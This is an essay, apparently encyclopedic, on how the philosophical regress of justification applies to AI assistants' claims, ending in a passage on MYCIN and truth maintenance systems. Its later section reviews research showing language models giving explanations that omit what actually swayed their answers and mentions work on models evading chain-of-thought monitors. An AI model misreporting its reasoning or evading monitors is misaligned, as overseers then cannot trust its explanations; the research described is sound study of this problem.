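# The regress of justification applied to AI assertions

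## What is the regress of justification, and how does it reach an AI system's claims?

The regress of justification is a problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief. A reason given for a claim is itself a claim, so a listener can ask for a reason for it too. The chain of reasons must then stop somewhere, loop back on itself, or go on forever. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether any of these chains can support the original claim.

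The problem reaches AI systems because people now ask them the same questions. For example, an assistant that runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, might correctly tell a user that mixing household bleach with ammonia releases toxic gas. The user asks how it knows, and it replies that poison centres warn against the mixture. The user then asks how it knows that the poison centres are right, and keeps questioning each new answer. Philosophers dispute whether such output counts as assertion in the full sense, but the user's question is sensible either way.

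### The modes of Agrippa

The classic version of the problem comes from the Pyrrhonists, Greek sceptics who suspended judgement by opposing every argument with an equally strong one. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook probably from the second or third century CE, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes", or standard ways to make someone suspend judgement. He credits them to later sceptics, and the ancient biographer Diogenes Laërtius names Agrippa as their inventor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), Agrippa probably lived at the end of the first century BCE.

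Two of the modes concern conflict, either between people's opinions or between how things look to different observers. The other three arise when somebody tries to settle the conflict by argument. Suppose a forum post calls the mixture harmless. The user now has two opposed claims and wants to know the assistant's grounds for its own.

The assistant might say that this is established chemistry and offer nothing more. Sextus calls this the mode of hypothesis, in which the speaker starts from a claim that he asks the other side to grant without proof. Or the assistant might cite the poison centres, defend the centres by citing chemistry textbooks, and defend the textbooks by pointing out that poison centres see the injuries the textbooks predict. In this circular or reciprocal mode, each claim needs the other to confirm it, and Sextus concludes that neither can establish the other. Or the assistant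 might give a new reason each time. The textbooks rest on experiments, the experiments on instruments, the instruments on calibration against other instruments, and so on without end, so the proof has no starting point.

Sextus Empiricus spends the most effort on bare assumption, and his objections are still the strongest. If one speaker may assume something without proof, an opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite. A speaker who assumes something true makes it look suspect by not proving it, and one who assumes something false builds on an unsound foundation. And if assumption is good enough, the speaker could simply assume the disputed claim itself. On this view, an assistant that defends its opening claim about toxic gas by assuming "established chemistry" could just as well have assumed the claim.

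No fourth outcome exists. A chain of reasons either ends or does not, and if it ends, it ends either in a claim that has already appeared in it or in one that has not. Aristotle had considered much the same division in the *Posterior Analytics*, long before Agrippa, and opted for first principles that need no proof. Modern writers call the three-way choice Agrippa's trilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein turn it into a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

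1. A justified belief is either basic (it has its justification from something other than its relations to further beliefs) or inferential (it owes its justification at least partly to other beliefs).
2. There are no basic justified beliefs.
3. So every justified belief has its justification from its place in a chain of beliefs.
4. Every such chain is infinite, contains a circle or contains a belief that lacks justification.
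5. No belief gets justification from an infinite chain.
6. No belief gets justification from a circular chain.
7. No belief gets justification from a chain that contains unjustified beliefs.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

Steps 3 and 8 follow from the steps above them, and steps 1 and 4 are nearly true by definition, so anyone who wants to keep some justified beliefs has to find a fault in one of the other steps. The sceptic does not have to believe the premises. A Pyrrhonist suspends judgement about everything, including this argument, and leaves the problem to people who find each step plausible.

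Scholars disagree about what Sextus meant the three modes to do. Jonathan Barnes reads him as condemning all three shapes of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Sextus rejects this reading, partly because a Pyrrhonist is not supposed to hold a settled doctrine about good and bad argument. Gisela Striker suggests that he was holding his opponents to their own standards, and Benjamin Morison suggests that he used the modes to construct equally strong opposing arguments.

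This quarrel about an ancient text bears on what we can conclude from a failed defence. If someone argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so, the argument is terrible, but hearing it is no reason to suspend judgement about its conclusion. Barnes avoids this problem by saying that we should suspend judgement when the bad argument is all we have to go on. Similarly, if the assistant defends the bleach warning with a circular argument, the user has found a fault in the defence, but chemistry that the assistant never mentioned may still support the warning.

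### Three answers and a refusal

Foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism each accept one outcome of the trilemma and deny that it is a defect. Scepticism refuses all three.

Foundationalism is the view that chains of reasons end in claims or inputs that have justification without support from further claims. Foundationalists therefore reject premise 2. They agree with Sextus that the chain stops, but they deny that a proper stopping point is a bare assumption, because something other than a further claim supports it. The usual candidate for this support is experience. Someone who looks at a tomato in good light is justified, without argument, in believing that a tomato is there (or, on the more cautious, traditional version, only that it looks that way). Foundationalists disagree about what justifies such a basic belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*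 mentions two possibilities, that the belief merely reports the contents of sensation or memory or that a reliable faculty produced it. A model that works on text alone has no obvious counterpart to seeing a tomato. The nearest candidates are axioms it states, its training text, and pages it retrieves.

Coherentism is the view that claims are justified by belonging to a body of claims that support one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of scepticism, coherentists object to the picture of a chain that enters at step 3, in which support runs one way and applies to single beliefs. They say that support runs in both directions and applies primarily to whole systems, so a more coherent system of beliefs is better justified than a less coherent one. The textbooks and the poison centres would then be parts of a large, well-connected body of claims, and their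 reliance on each other would not be a problem.

Infinitism, by far the least popular of the three views, holds that a claim is justified only if an infinite series of non-repeating reasons is available for it. Infinitists therefore reject premise 5. Since nobody has ever recited an infinite series, they require only that a further reason be available whenever a questioner asks for one.

The sceptic accepts premises 2, 5, 6 and 7 together and suspends judgement. Some philosophers instead reject premise 7, even though it looks like a truism. Following Wittgenstein, they say that chains of reasons end in commitments, often called hinges, that are neither justified nor unjustified.

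Foundationalists have long used the regress to support their own view, arguing that circles and infinite series fail, so there must be foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that even if they both fail, it follows only that any justification we have must rest on foundations. A sceptic can still say that we have no justification. James Pryor prefers to argue from examples, such as the belief that one has a headache, which does not seem to depend on any other belief.

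### Two regresses

So far "the regress" has meant two different things. The dialectical regress concerns what a speaker can say when questioned, and the structural regress concerns what a claim's justification consists of, whether or not anyone asks.

The structural regress comes from the principle that to have justification for believing P on the basis of E, I need justification for believing E. If I expect Fred to die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but my belief about the cancer is only a hunch, then I have no justification for expecting his death either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on foundationalism adds a more controversial second clause, that I also need justification for believing that E makes P probable. If I predict Fred's death from a short line on his palm, I may be right about the line but have no reason to think that palm lines are related to length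 of life. With both clauses in place, every inference requires two further justifications, and each of these requires two more. Many philosophers, including some foundationalists, think the second clause is too demanding because requiring it confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it.

The dialectical regress arises in conversation. In *Assertions Only?*, Bronner (2013) has a character named Bea who responds to every statement about tomorrow's rain by asking why she should think it true, much as the user does with the assistant. Bronner says that "justifying an assertion" can mean either giving a speaker the right to make it or defending it once he has made it. He focuses on defence and disputes the common assumption that only another assertion can defend an assertion. If I say that my watch is broken and you doubt it, I can answer you by showing you the smashed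 watch. You cannot then ask me to justify the watch, because a watch is not the kind of thing that is true or false.

Showing therefore ends one line of questioning, at least for claims that the senses can check. Bea can still ask why the thing on display is relevant, and Bronner concedes that no further display will settle that. Her question is the conversational counterpart of the clause about palm lines. An assistant that puts a poison centre's page on the user's screen shows that the page carries the warning, but displaying the page cannot show whether such a page makes the warning likely to be true.

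Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, takes opposite sides on the dialectical and epistemic problems, which is good evidence that they are distinct. He is an egalitarian about dialogue, holding that every assertion needs a defence when somebody challenges it, but a foundationalist about justification. A person who believes something because she sees it may have all the justification the belief needs, even though she cannot share her visual experience with a doubter. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, divides the problems differently and defends infinitism as an answer to the dialectical one, whereas infinitism's main proponents have offered it chiefly as an answer to the epistemic one. Some philosophers also allow that a circular argument might confer justification even though it will not persuade a doubter.

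The two regresses are especially easy to confuse with an assistant, because the user sees only the conversation. An assistant that fluently answers every "how do you know?" succeeds in the dialectical regress, but its claim about the gas may not have the support its answers describe. An assistant that gives no answer to the second question may still have made a claim with excellent support.

### Having reasons, and holding a claim because of them

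Someone can have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. For example, a cleaner might know enough chemistry to work out that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, but believe it only because a horoscope warned her off ammonia. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification, because good reasons are available to her, but lacks doxastic justification, because she doesn't hold the belief for those reasons. The missing link between her reasons and her belief is called basing, and many philosophers take it to be at least partly causal.

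The corresponding contrast for an AI system is between stated reasons, which the system writes down for its claim, and operative reasons, which are the information and steps that produced the claim. The stated reasons may be true, relevant and sufficient to persuade a careful chemist, yet have played no part in producing the sentence about toxic gas.

Philosophers also disagree about where justification can come from, as Clayton Littlejohn describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the thinker, so two thinkers who are internally alike have justification for the same beliefs. Some internalists take "internal" to mean what the thinker can reach by reflection, and others take it to mean the thinker's whole mental life. Externalists deny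 that justification depends only on internal matters. One well-known externalist view, reliabilism, ties justification to whether the process that produced a belief yields mostly true beliefs.

Each side has its favourite cases. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having any such power. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour expects us to say that the belief lacks justification, since from where Norman stands it might as well be a guess. Amia Srinivasan answers with Nour, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist and cannot say what he did to give that impression. He is racist, and she has picked up on subtle cues without noticing that she did. Here many people incline the other way, and Srinivasan holds that Nour knows, and has justification for what she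 believes. (Externalists need not defend Norman, either. Some of them require suitable internal conditions as well as a reliable process.)

A language model that is usually right about household chemicals, but has no record of what makes it right, somewhat resembles both Norman and Nour. Applying the internalist's test to the model requires first deciding what counts as internal to it. Littlejohn's entry notes that the pH of a person's blood is internal for philosophers of mind but external for epistemologists, because it is in the body but isn't part of the person's perspective. The numbers inside a model may be like blood pH in this respect. The text in front of the model while it composes an answer seems more accessible to it, though calling that a perspective takes a side in a dispute about machine minds.

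### What lies behind the assistant's answer

The sentence about toxic gas can draw on several different sources, and each gives the assistant a possible answer when the user asks how it knows.

Pretraining comes first. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They then adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. For the token x_t at position t, the standard procedure lowers the quantity

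−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stands there. The quantity is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. It measures the fit between prediction and text, and the truth of the text does not enter into it. After enough safety leaflets, product labels and chemistry lessons, the model gives a high probability to "gas" or "fumes" after a sentence that begins with bleach, ammonia and "toxic". To answer a user it computes probabilities for the next token, the software selects one, and the process repeats with the longer text.

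The assistant can now offer either of two further claims as a reason: that many texts report the danger, or that systems with this kind of training usually get such facts right. Its parameters contain no index linking a sentence to the documents behind it, so an assistant with no other resources that says "many safety leaflets warn of this" is making a new prediction about what leaflets say.

Later training changes which answers the model tends to give. Developers write sample answers for it to imitate. They also have people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and they adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more probable. On some tasks they use automatic checks instead, such as whether a program runs. In the bleach case, this training may be why the assistant volunteers the warning and puts it in the first line. The judges' preference for answers like this one can then be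 offered as a reason for the warning, and the user can ask what the judges knew about chemistry.

The company that deploys the assistant usually places written instructions before the conversation, and the model's predictions depend on them as they do on the user's words. The instructions might include a line such as "warn users about dangerous combinations of household products", or even a list of the combinations. The assistant could then offer the instruction as its reason, either as a rule it follows or as a premise that implies the warning.

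Many assistants can also search. A separate program looks for pages that match the question and adds passages from them to the text the model works from. If a passage comes from a poison centre, the assistant can name the centre, quote the warning and link to the page. The user can then read the source, which was impossible with the training text.

Tools extend this beyond documents. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as text, which the assistant could offer as its reason. A query to a database of chemical hazards might return an entry that lists bleach and ammonia as incompatible. A program that balances equations might confirm that the atoms match on both sides of NaOCl + NH₃ → NH₂Cl + NaOH, where NH₂Cl is monochloramine. The user can often run the same query, so a tool result is the closest thing on the list to pulling out the broken watch.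 Bea's question about relevance still applies, because a balanced equation does not show that the reaction takes place in a bucket.

Finally, the model may write out reasoning before it answers. It might write that household bleach contains sodium hypochlorite, that hypochlorite reacts with ammonia to form chloramines, that chloramines are toxic and escape as vapour, and that the mixture is therefore dangerous. Of all the materials, this reasoning looks most like a justification in the philosopher's sense, because it has a conclusion and premises that the assistant can offer and the user can question. The model generated the premises the same way as the conclusion, token by token, from its parameters and the text before it.

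When the user asks "how do you know?", the model generates its reply in the same way, from the conversation so far, and nothing guarantees that the reply will name whichever of these materials produced the warning. An assistant that answered from its parameters alone may cite a poison centre's page that no program retrieved. The page may well exist and say what the assistant claims. In that case the user has a good reason to keep the two bottles apart, but a false belief about where the warning came from.

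## Does an AI system have reasons for what it says, or only state some?

The regress starts only if someone owes a reason when a listener asks for one, and if the claim rests on something, so that the reasons offered for it can be the right or the wrong ones. We usually take both conditions for granted between people. Both are doubtful when an assistant supports a warning by citing a poison centre's page it never retrieved. Perhaps the assistant has not really asserted anything and so owes the user no reason, and its warning may rest on something other than the reasons it gives.

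### Why "how do you know?" is a fair reply

In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri (2016) describes a drive to the hospital before the birth of a baby. When he announced that they would arrive in ten minutes, his two-year-old daughter asked how he knew, and he had no answer ready. Her question was clearly relevant, even though it was about him and his statement was about the journey. Turri explains this with the rule that you should assert something only if you know it. Anyone who makes an assertion therefore presents himself as knowing it, and asking "how do you know?" is a way to check whether he does.

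This rule, the knowledge norm, would explain other habits of speech. People ask the time by saying "do you know what time it is?" If you ask me how many quarts there are in a litre, "sorry, I don't know" is an acceptable reply, even though you didn't ask what I know. "Do you really know that?" is ruder than "how do you know?", and "you don't know that!" is ruder still, which makes sense if all three challenge the speaker's authority, some more openly than others. "The match is today, but I don't know whether it is" sounds like a contradiction, although both halves could be true.

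Turri thinks the evidence settles whether a speaker may assert something false on good grounds, but later experiments have reopened the question. In one of his studies, Maria wrongly believes that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants said that she should not tell a guest she has it, which suggests that good grounds are not enough if the claim is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Reuter and Brössel objected that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that Turri had asked what she *should* say rather than what she was permitted to say. When they changed both details, most participants' answers supported the view that justified belief is enough. Kneer got similar results, and his participants did not accept a hunch as good enough. The entry concludes that the latest studies favour a justification norm,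 but it calls for more research.

The choice between the two rules makes little difference to the regress. Under either rule, a speaker who says that mixing bleach and ammonia releases toxic gas implies that he has good support for the claim, so a listener may ask what the support is. A rule that required only belief would make a difference, because "I just think so" would then be a complete answer.

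Neither rule quite creates a duty to answer, though. Nour cannot say what revealed her host's racism, but she may still know that he is racist. If she does, she obeys the knowledge norm when she says so. We need a further account of assertion to explain why she owes her friends anything more when they ask.

The obligation to defend what one asserts is central to Robert Brandom's account, on which someone who makes an assertion commits himself to answering legitimate challenges and authorises his hearers to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane's version allows a speaker to pass the duty of defence to another asserter on whose testimony he relies. A speaker who can neither give grounds nor defer has to withdraw the claim. The duty also separates asserting from assuming. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* explains, Kölbel holds that a speaker who assumes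 something for the sake of argument has no obligation to justify it on request. This helps explain what is wrong with the speaker in Sextus's mode of hypothesis, who wants the other side to treat his claim as established but accepts only the duties of someone making an assumption.

Suppose a nurse at a poison centre warns a man about the two bottles, and he warns his neighbour. If she asks how he knows, he can meet his obligation to justify the warning by sending her to the nurse, even if he knows no chemistry. The nurse may refer the question to a toxicologist, but eventually someone has to give grounds for the claim or withdraw it. If the warning came from an AI assistant instead, the man could still say "the assistant told me", but this would meet his obligation only if the assistant, or somebody behind it, had also taken on an obligation to justify the claim.

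A challenge does not oblige a speaker to give reasons if the people talking have already settled the matter. The philosopher Michael Williams has built a theory of justification around claims that count as justified by default until someone gives a reason to doubt them.

### Who must answer for a machine?

The case for treating chatbots as asserters is better than it may look. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that being informative is arguably part of what a chatbot is for, and that many uses of chatbots depend on their output being informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to present some sentences as fact and others as fiction. Otherwise it would make no sense to complain of "hallucination" when a chatbot invents a court case but not when it makes up a short story we asked for. And unlike a thermometer, a chatbot will usually defend, explain or retract its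 claim when challenged, much as Brandom's speaker would.

There are also serious objections to the view that chatbots make assertions. Ants that happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would have asserted nothing, because they neither understand the words nor intend to say anything. On Paul Grice's classic analysis, a speaker must also intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise this intention, and intend that recognition to be part of why the hearer forms the belief. It is doubtful that chatbots have such intentions, but the same is true of some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some autistic speakers clearly make assertions even though they fail tests of whether they can tell what is believed from what is true.

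The most important objection for the regress concerns the duties that come with assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs function only as probable continuations of a text. Further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to the supporting evidence), may give the outputs a descriptive function. The second requirement is harder to meet, because sanctions work only if listeners track a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that users can track a chatbot's reliability, and that some chatbots are sensitive to this tracking because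 human ratings shape them in training. But they argue that nothing can be bad for a system that has no interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots have any.

To support this, Butlin and Viebahn use the example, quoted by Williams and Bayne, of a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to a loss of credibility, but it does not seem to assert the temperature or suffer a penalty. If assistants are like this, then an assistant can produce an answer to the next "why?" but has no obligation to give one, and a man who says "the assistant told me" has not deferred to anyone. However, the example may prove less than Butlin and Viebahn want, because the thermometer also cannot give a reason for a reading or withdraw a reading shown to be wrong. That could be why we refuse to call its readings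 assertions, whether or not it has interests.

Williams and Bayne accept most of the objections but draw a weaker conclusion from them. A toddler who answers "what did you do today?" with "zoo!" only partly understands the words and what the listener knows, and does not care about a reputation for accuracy. She is on her way to making assertions but does not quite make them yet. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and put chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of strengths and gaps. Green and Michel hold that speech acts such as promising, asserting and betting are all-or-nothing.

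Even if assertion comes in degrees, it is unclear what a partial duty to answer would require. When a toddler says "zoo!", a parent is normally nearby to confirm the story. Proto-assertion explains why it feels natural to ask the assistant the next "why?" and why the reply may be worth hearing, but someone else may still have to take responsibility for it.

A more demanding conception of assertion comes from Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, who reserves the word for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word. His argument turns on what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take properly into account what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. It goes as follows:

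1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, one must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do.
5. That requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Defenders of machine assertion reply that when an airport loudspeaker announces a delay, passengers seem to learn about it in the same way whether a person or a computer produced the words. So even if we call the computer's output "quasi-assertion", it may serve the same function as assertion. Almotahari takes this reply seriously, but answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, it transmits knowledge in a different way from ours.

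The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which Almotahari supports with a claim about reciprocity. If two people share a project and only one of them considers the other, the other is mooching. So if models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return, and he thinks we don't. But a well-tuned assistant adjusts its answers to what the user is trying to find out. If that counts as discursive respect, by his reasoning we owe it respect in return. If it doesn't, the most likely reason is that the assistant does not deliberate. That would bring back the dispute about whether models have beliefs and intentions, which he had hoped to avoid.

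Almotahari suggests that a language model might be more like a reliable clock than a person who tells you the time. We don't ask a clock how it knows the time, but we can ask whoever set it or compare it with another clock. On this view, it is a mistake to ask the assistant how it knows something, but reasonable to ask the people who built or tested it why we should rely on it.

Other philosophers treat those people as the real speakers. Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. The comparison works well when a person or organisation has adopted the machine's words as its own. For example, if a caretaker puts the assistant's warning on a notice in the laundry room, residents can reasonably ask him to defend it. But in an ordinary chat, as Williams and Bayne object, nobody obviously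 plays the father's role, since no human chose or endorsed the sentence.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that in such cases nobody may be responsible. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning after its owner takes it home. If it orders socks when the owner asked for chocolate, Amazon owes the apology. But if it wrongly says that the sun is shining, a complaint to Amazon seems misplaced, because the manual warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and the engineers could neither control nor predict what it said. The owner is still owed an apology or an excuse, but there is no one to give it. Löhr would broaden our idea of responsibility so that it can apply to the chatbot, rather than deny that such machines speak.

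Löhr's argument depends heavily on learning, but many assistants run on a model whose parameters the developer fixed before release. The developer of such a model cannot explain each sentence, but it can test how often the model is right about household chemicals and publish the result. That would answer the next "why?" with evidence about the process, as a reliabilist wants, but it would not be the assistant's own reason for the warning.

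In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili does not choose between definitions of assertion. He argues that machine utterances fit different definitions to different degrees, which would explain why we feel both that chatbots can assert things and that they can't. This is probably the right approach to the regress, because the definitions differ most on who has the duty to answer. Under all of them, the user can still ask what supports the claim.

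If assistants do take part in Brandom's practice, what they say should show it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested this on one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments. He then pushed the model to use morally loaded words, and separately told it to suppose an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly withdraw what it had said. One answer from one model is thin evidence, but withdrawal was a good thing to test because it is the only honest option left to a speaker who has run out of grounds.

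Speakers can also limit what they will have to defend by saying "probably" or "I think". *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 225 argumentative texts, divided equally between human experts, other human writers, and models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguished words that tie a claim to some evidence or a definite degree of confidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without doing either. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human ones. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, which told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers had no such instruction. Still, such a hedge gives a reader very little idea of how much the writer is prepared to defend.

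### What the claim rests on

Even if somebody takes on the duty to answer and answers well, the assistant may not have based its warning on the reasons in the answer. On the causal account of basing, a reason must help to produce or sustain the belief. Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a reading of fortune-telling cards. The reading leads him to re-examine the evidence, where he finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He sees that the argument is good, but the crime arouses such strong feelings that he could not believe the conclusion without the cards. Lehrer says that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Many defenders of the causal account say that he doesn't, however well he argues in court.

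An auditor can leave that dispute open because she wants to know what would have changed the assistant's answer, which is a causal question whichever side is right about the lawyer. Lehrer's side also requires that the lawyer appreciate the force of his argument, and when a model writes out an argument, that is weak evidence that it appreciates the argument's force.

The auditor can test a model in a way she could not test the lawyer, by asking the same model the same question twice with one detail changed. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that are now several generations old. Before the real multiple-choice question, they placed sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the real question too, and wrote step-by-step explanations that supported the choice without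 mentioning the pattern. In one case, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. It explained that such shots are part of football when the samples had no pattern, but that the phrase probably belonged to a different sport when every sample answer was (A).

Developers train later models to write much longer reasoning before they answer, which might have closed the gap between the reasons a model states and those that affect its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged it in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Omitting the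 hint is not lying, and the rest of the reasoning may have been sensible, but a reader who traced it back by asking "why?" at each step would never have found the hint.

Researchers can also look for operative reasons inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation roughly estimates the sum. Another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, and the researchers acknowledge that the method gives them a satisfying picture for only some prompts.

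This example is clearer than the hints because the stated reason is sound. Carrying the 1 does show that 36 + 59 = 95. The model gives a good justification for its answer, but the answer is not based on it. The model need not be hiding anything. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and it learned to add by whatever method made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in that process required the description to match the method.

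A model's operative reasons need not be worse than the ones it states. Williams and Bayne report that Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So a model's output can depend on something that tracks truth, at least for the kinds of statement they tested. A reason of this kind might be better than any the model would give if a user asked.

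Written reasoning can also be more informative than the hint experiments suggest. A model can use the professor's opinion without writing anything down, because it only has to copy an answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought", the usual name for this reasoning). It used clues that a model had to work out before they were any help. When this was too hard to do without writing, models that used the clue almost always wrote out their working. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between reasoning that rationalises an answer and reasoning that computes it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next token, so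 a long calculation has to pass through the text, where a reader can follow it.

A model can very likely produce the "toxic gas" in the bleach warning straight from its parameters, without a long calculation, so the written argument about hypochlorite and chloramines may contribute as little to the answer as carrying the 1. If the user asked how much chloramine a given quantity of each liquid could produce, the answer would probably depend on the written steps. But those steps would account only for the arithmetic, not for where the model got the reaction and the molecular weights.

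So a user who keeps asking "why?" may be following a different chain of reasons from the one that led to the warning. The stated chain might end in chemistry textbooks, while the actual one ends in a line of the company's instructions, or even in the user's own question, if he asked whether the mixture was *really* as dangerous as people say. Conversely, an assistant might retrieve the poison centre's page, rely on it, and then tell the user that the danger is common knowledge.

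Any proposed stopping point must therefore be able to support the claim if the chain ends there, and the system must actually have relied on it in producing the claim. A retrieved page may meet only the first condition, because it can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. A training document may meet only the second, if it shaped a sentence but gives no reason to believe it. A stated axiom may also fail the second condition, since an assistant can reach its answer some other way and then write down a principle that settles the question.

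## Can the chain end in axioms that the system states?

An assistant can write down reasons that had no part in its answer, and it keeps no record that would reveal the mismatch. Some older programs derived each claim by applying explicit rules to explicit facts and kept a record of this, so they could list the steps they had taken. These programs are useful for seeing where a chain of reasons ends when a system states everything it relies on.

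### Programs that recorded their reasons

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose drugs to treat it. The program used if-then rules supplied by medical experts. During a consultation it prompted the doctor for facts and stored each conclusion with the rule that had led to it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands that doctors could use to question the program. WHY showed the reason for requesting a piece of information, and HOW showed what supported a conclusion the program had already reached.

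In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that the organism belongs to the same family as *E. coli*. The doctor then types HOW to ask about the premises. For the oxygen premise, MYCIN shows another rule. For the staining result, it shows "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

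The chain can reasonably stop here because it ends in an observation made outside the program, when somebody looked at a stained slide, which is what a foundationalist wants. MYCIN also produced its explanations by looking up what it had done, so the reasons it gave were the reasons it actually used, which is often not true of assistants.

But every step also used a rule, and MYCIN had no record of why any of its rules was right. William Clancey discovered this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained none of this information. Clancey concluded in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the justifications for MYCIN's rules lay outside its rule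 base. The problem is the same as with the palm lines, because MYCIN had support for its premises but nothing to show that such premises support such conclusions.

Adding the missing reasons would not have been enough either, because Clancey saw no natural limit to them. An explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, teachers stop when they reach an idea the student already finds familiar, such as that people don't want black teeth. But familiarity is a poor guide to truth. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, although it still helps people remember the rule.

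The experts could not always have filled the gap either. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey had once thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he instead called it a "post-hoc design rationale", which helps later readers understand why somebody wrote the rule, and improve it, but does not prove it right.

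### Withdrawing a reason

A program that goes on learning also has to know what to give up when one of its reasons fails. Jon Doyle designed a system for this in 1979, which he called a truth maintenance system and later a reason maintenance system. It works alongside another program and keeps track of which claims that program should currently accept. Each recorded reason has the form

(I, O, c),

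which means: accept the claim c if you accept every claim in the list I and none of the claims in the list O. The second list allows for default assumptions, such as "this page is genuine, unless somebody reports a forgery". If both lists are empty, c is a premise, and the system accepts it without support from anything else.

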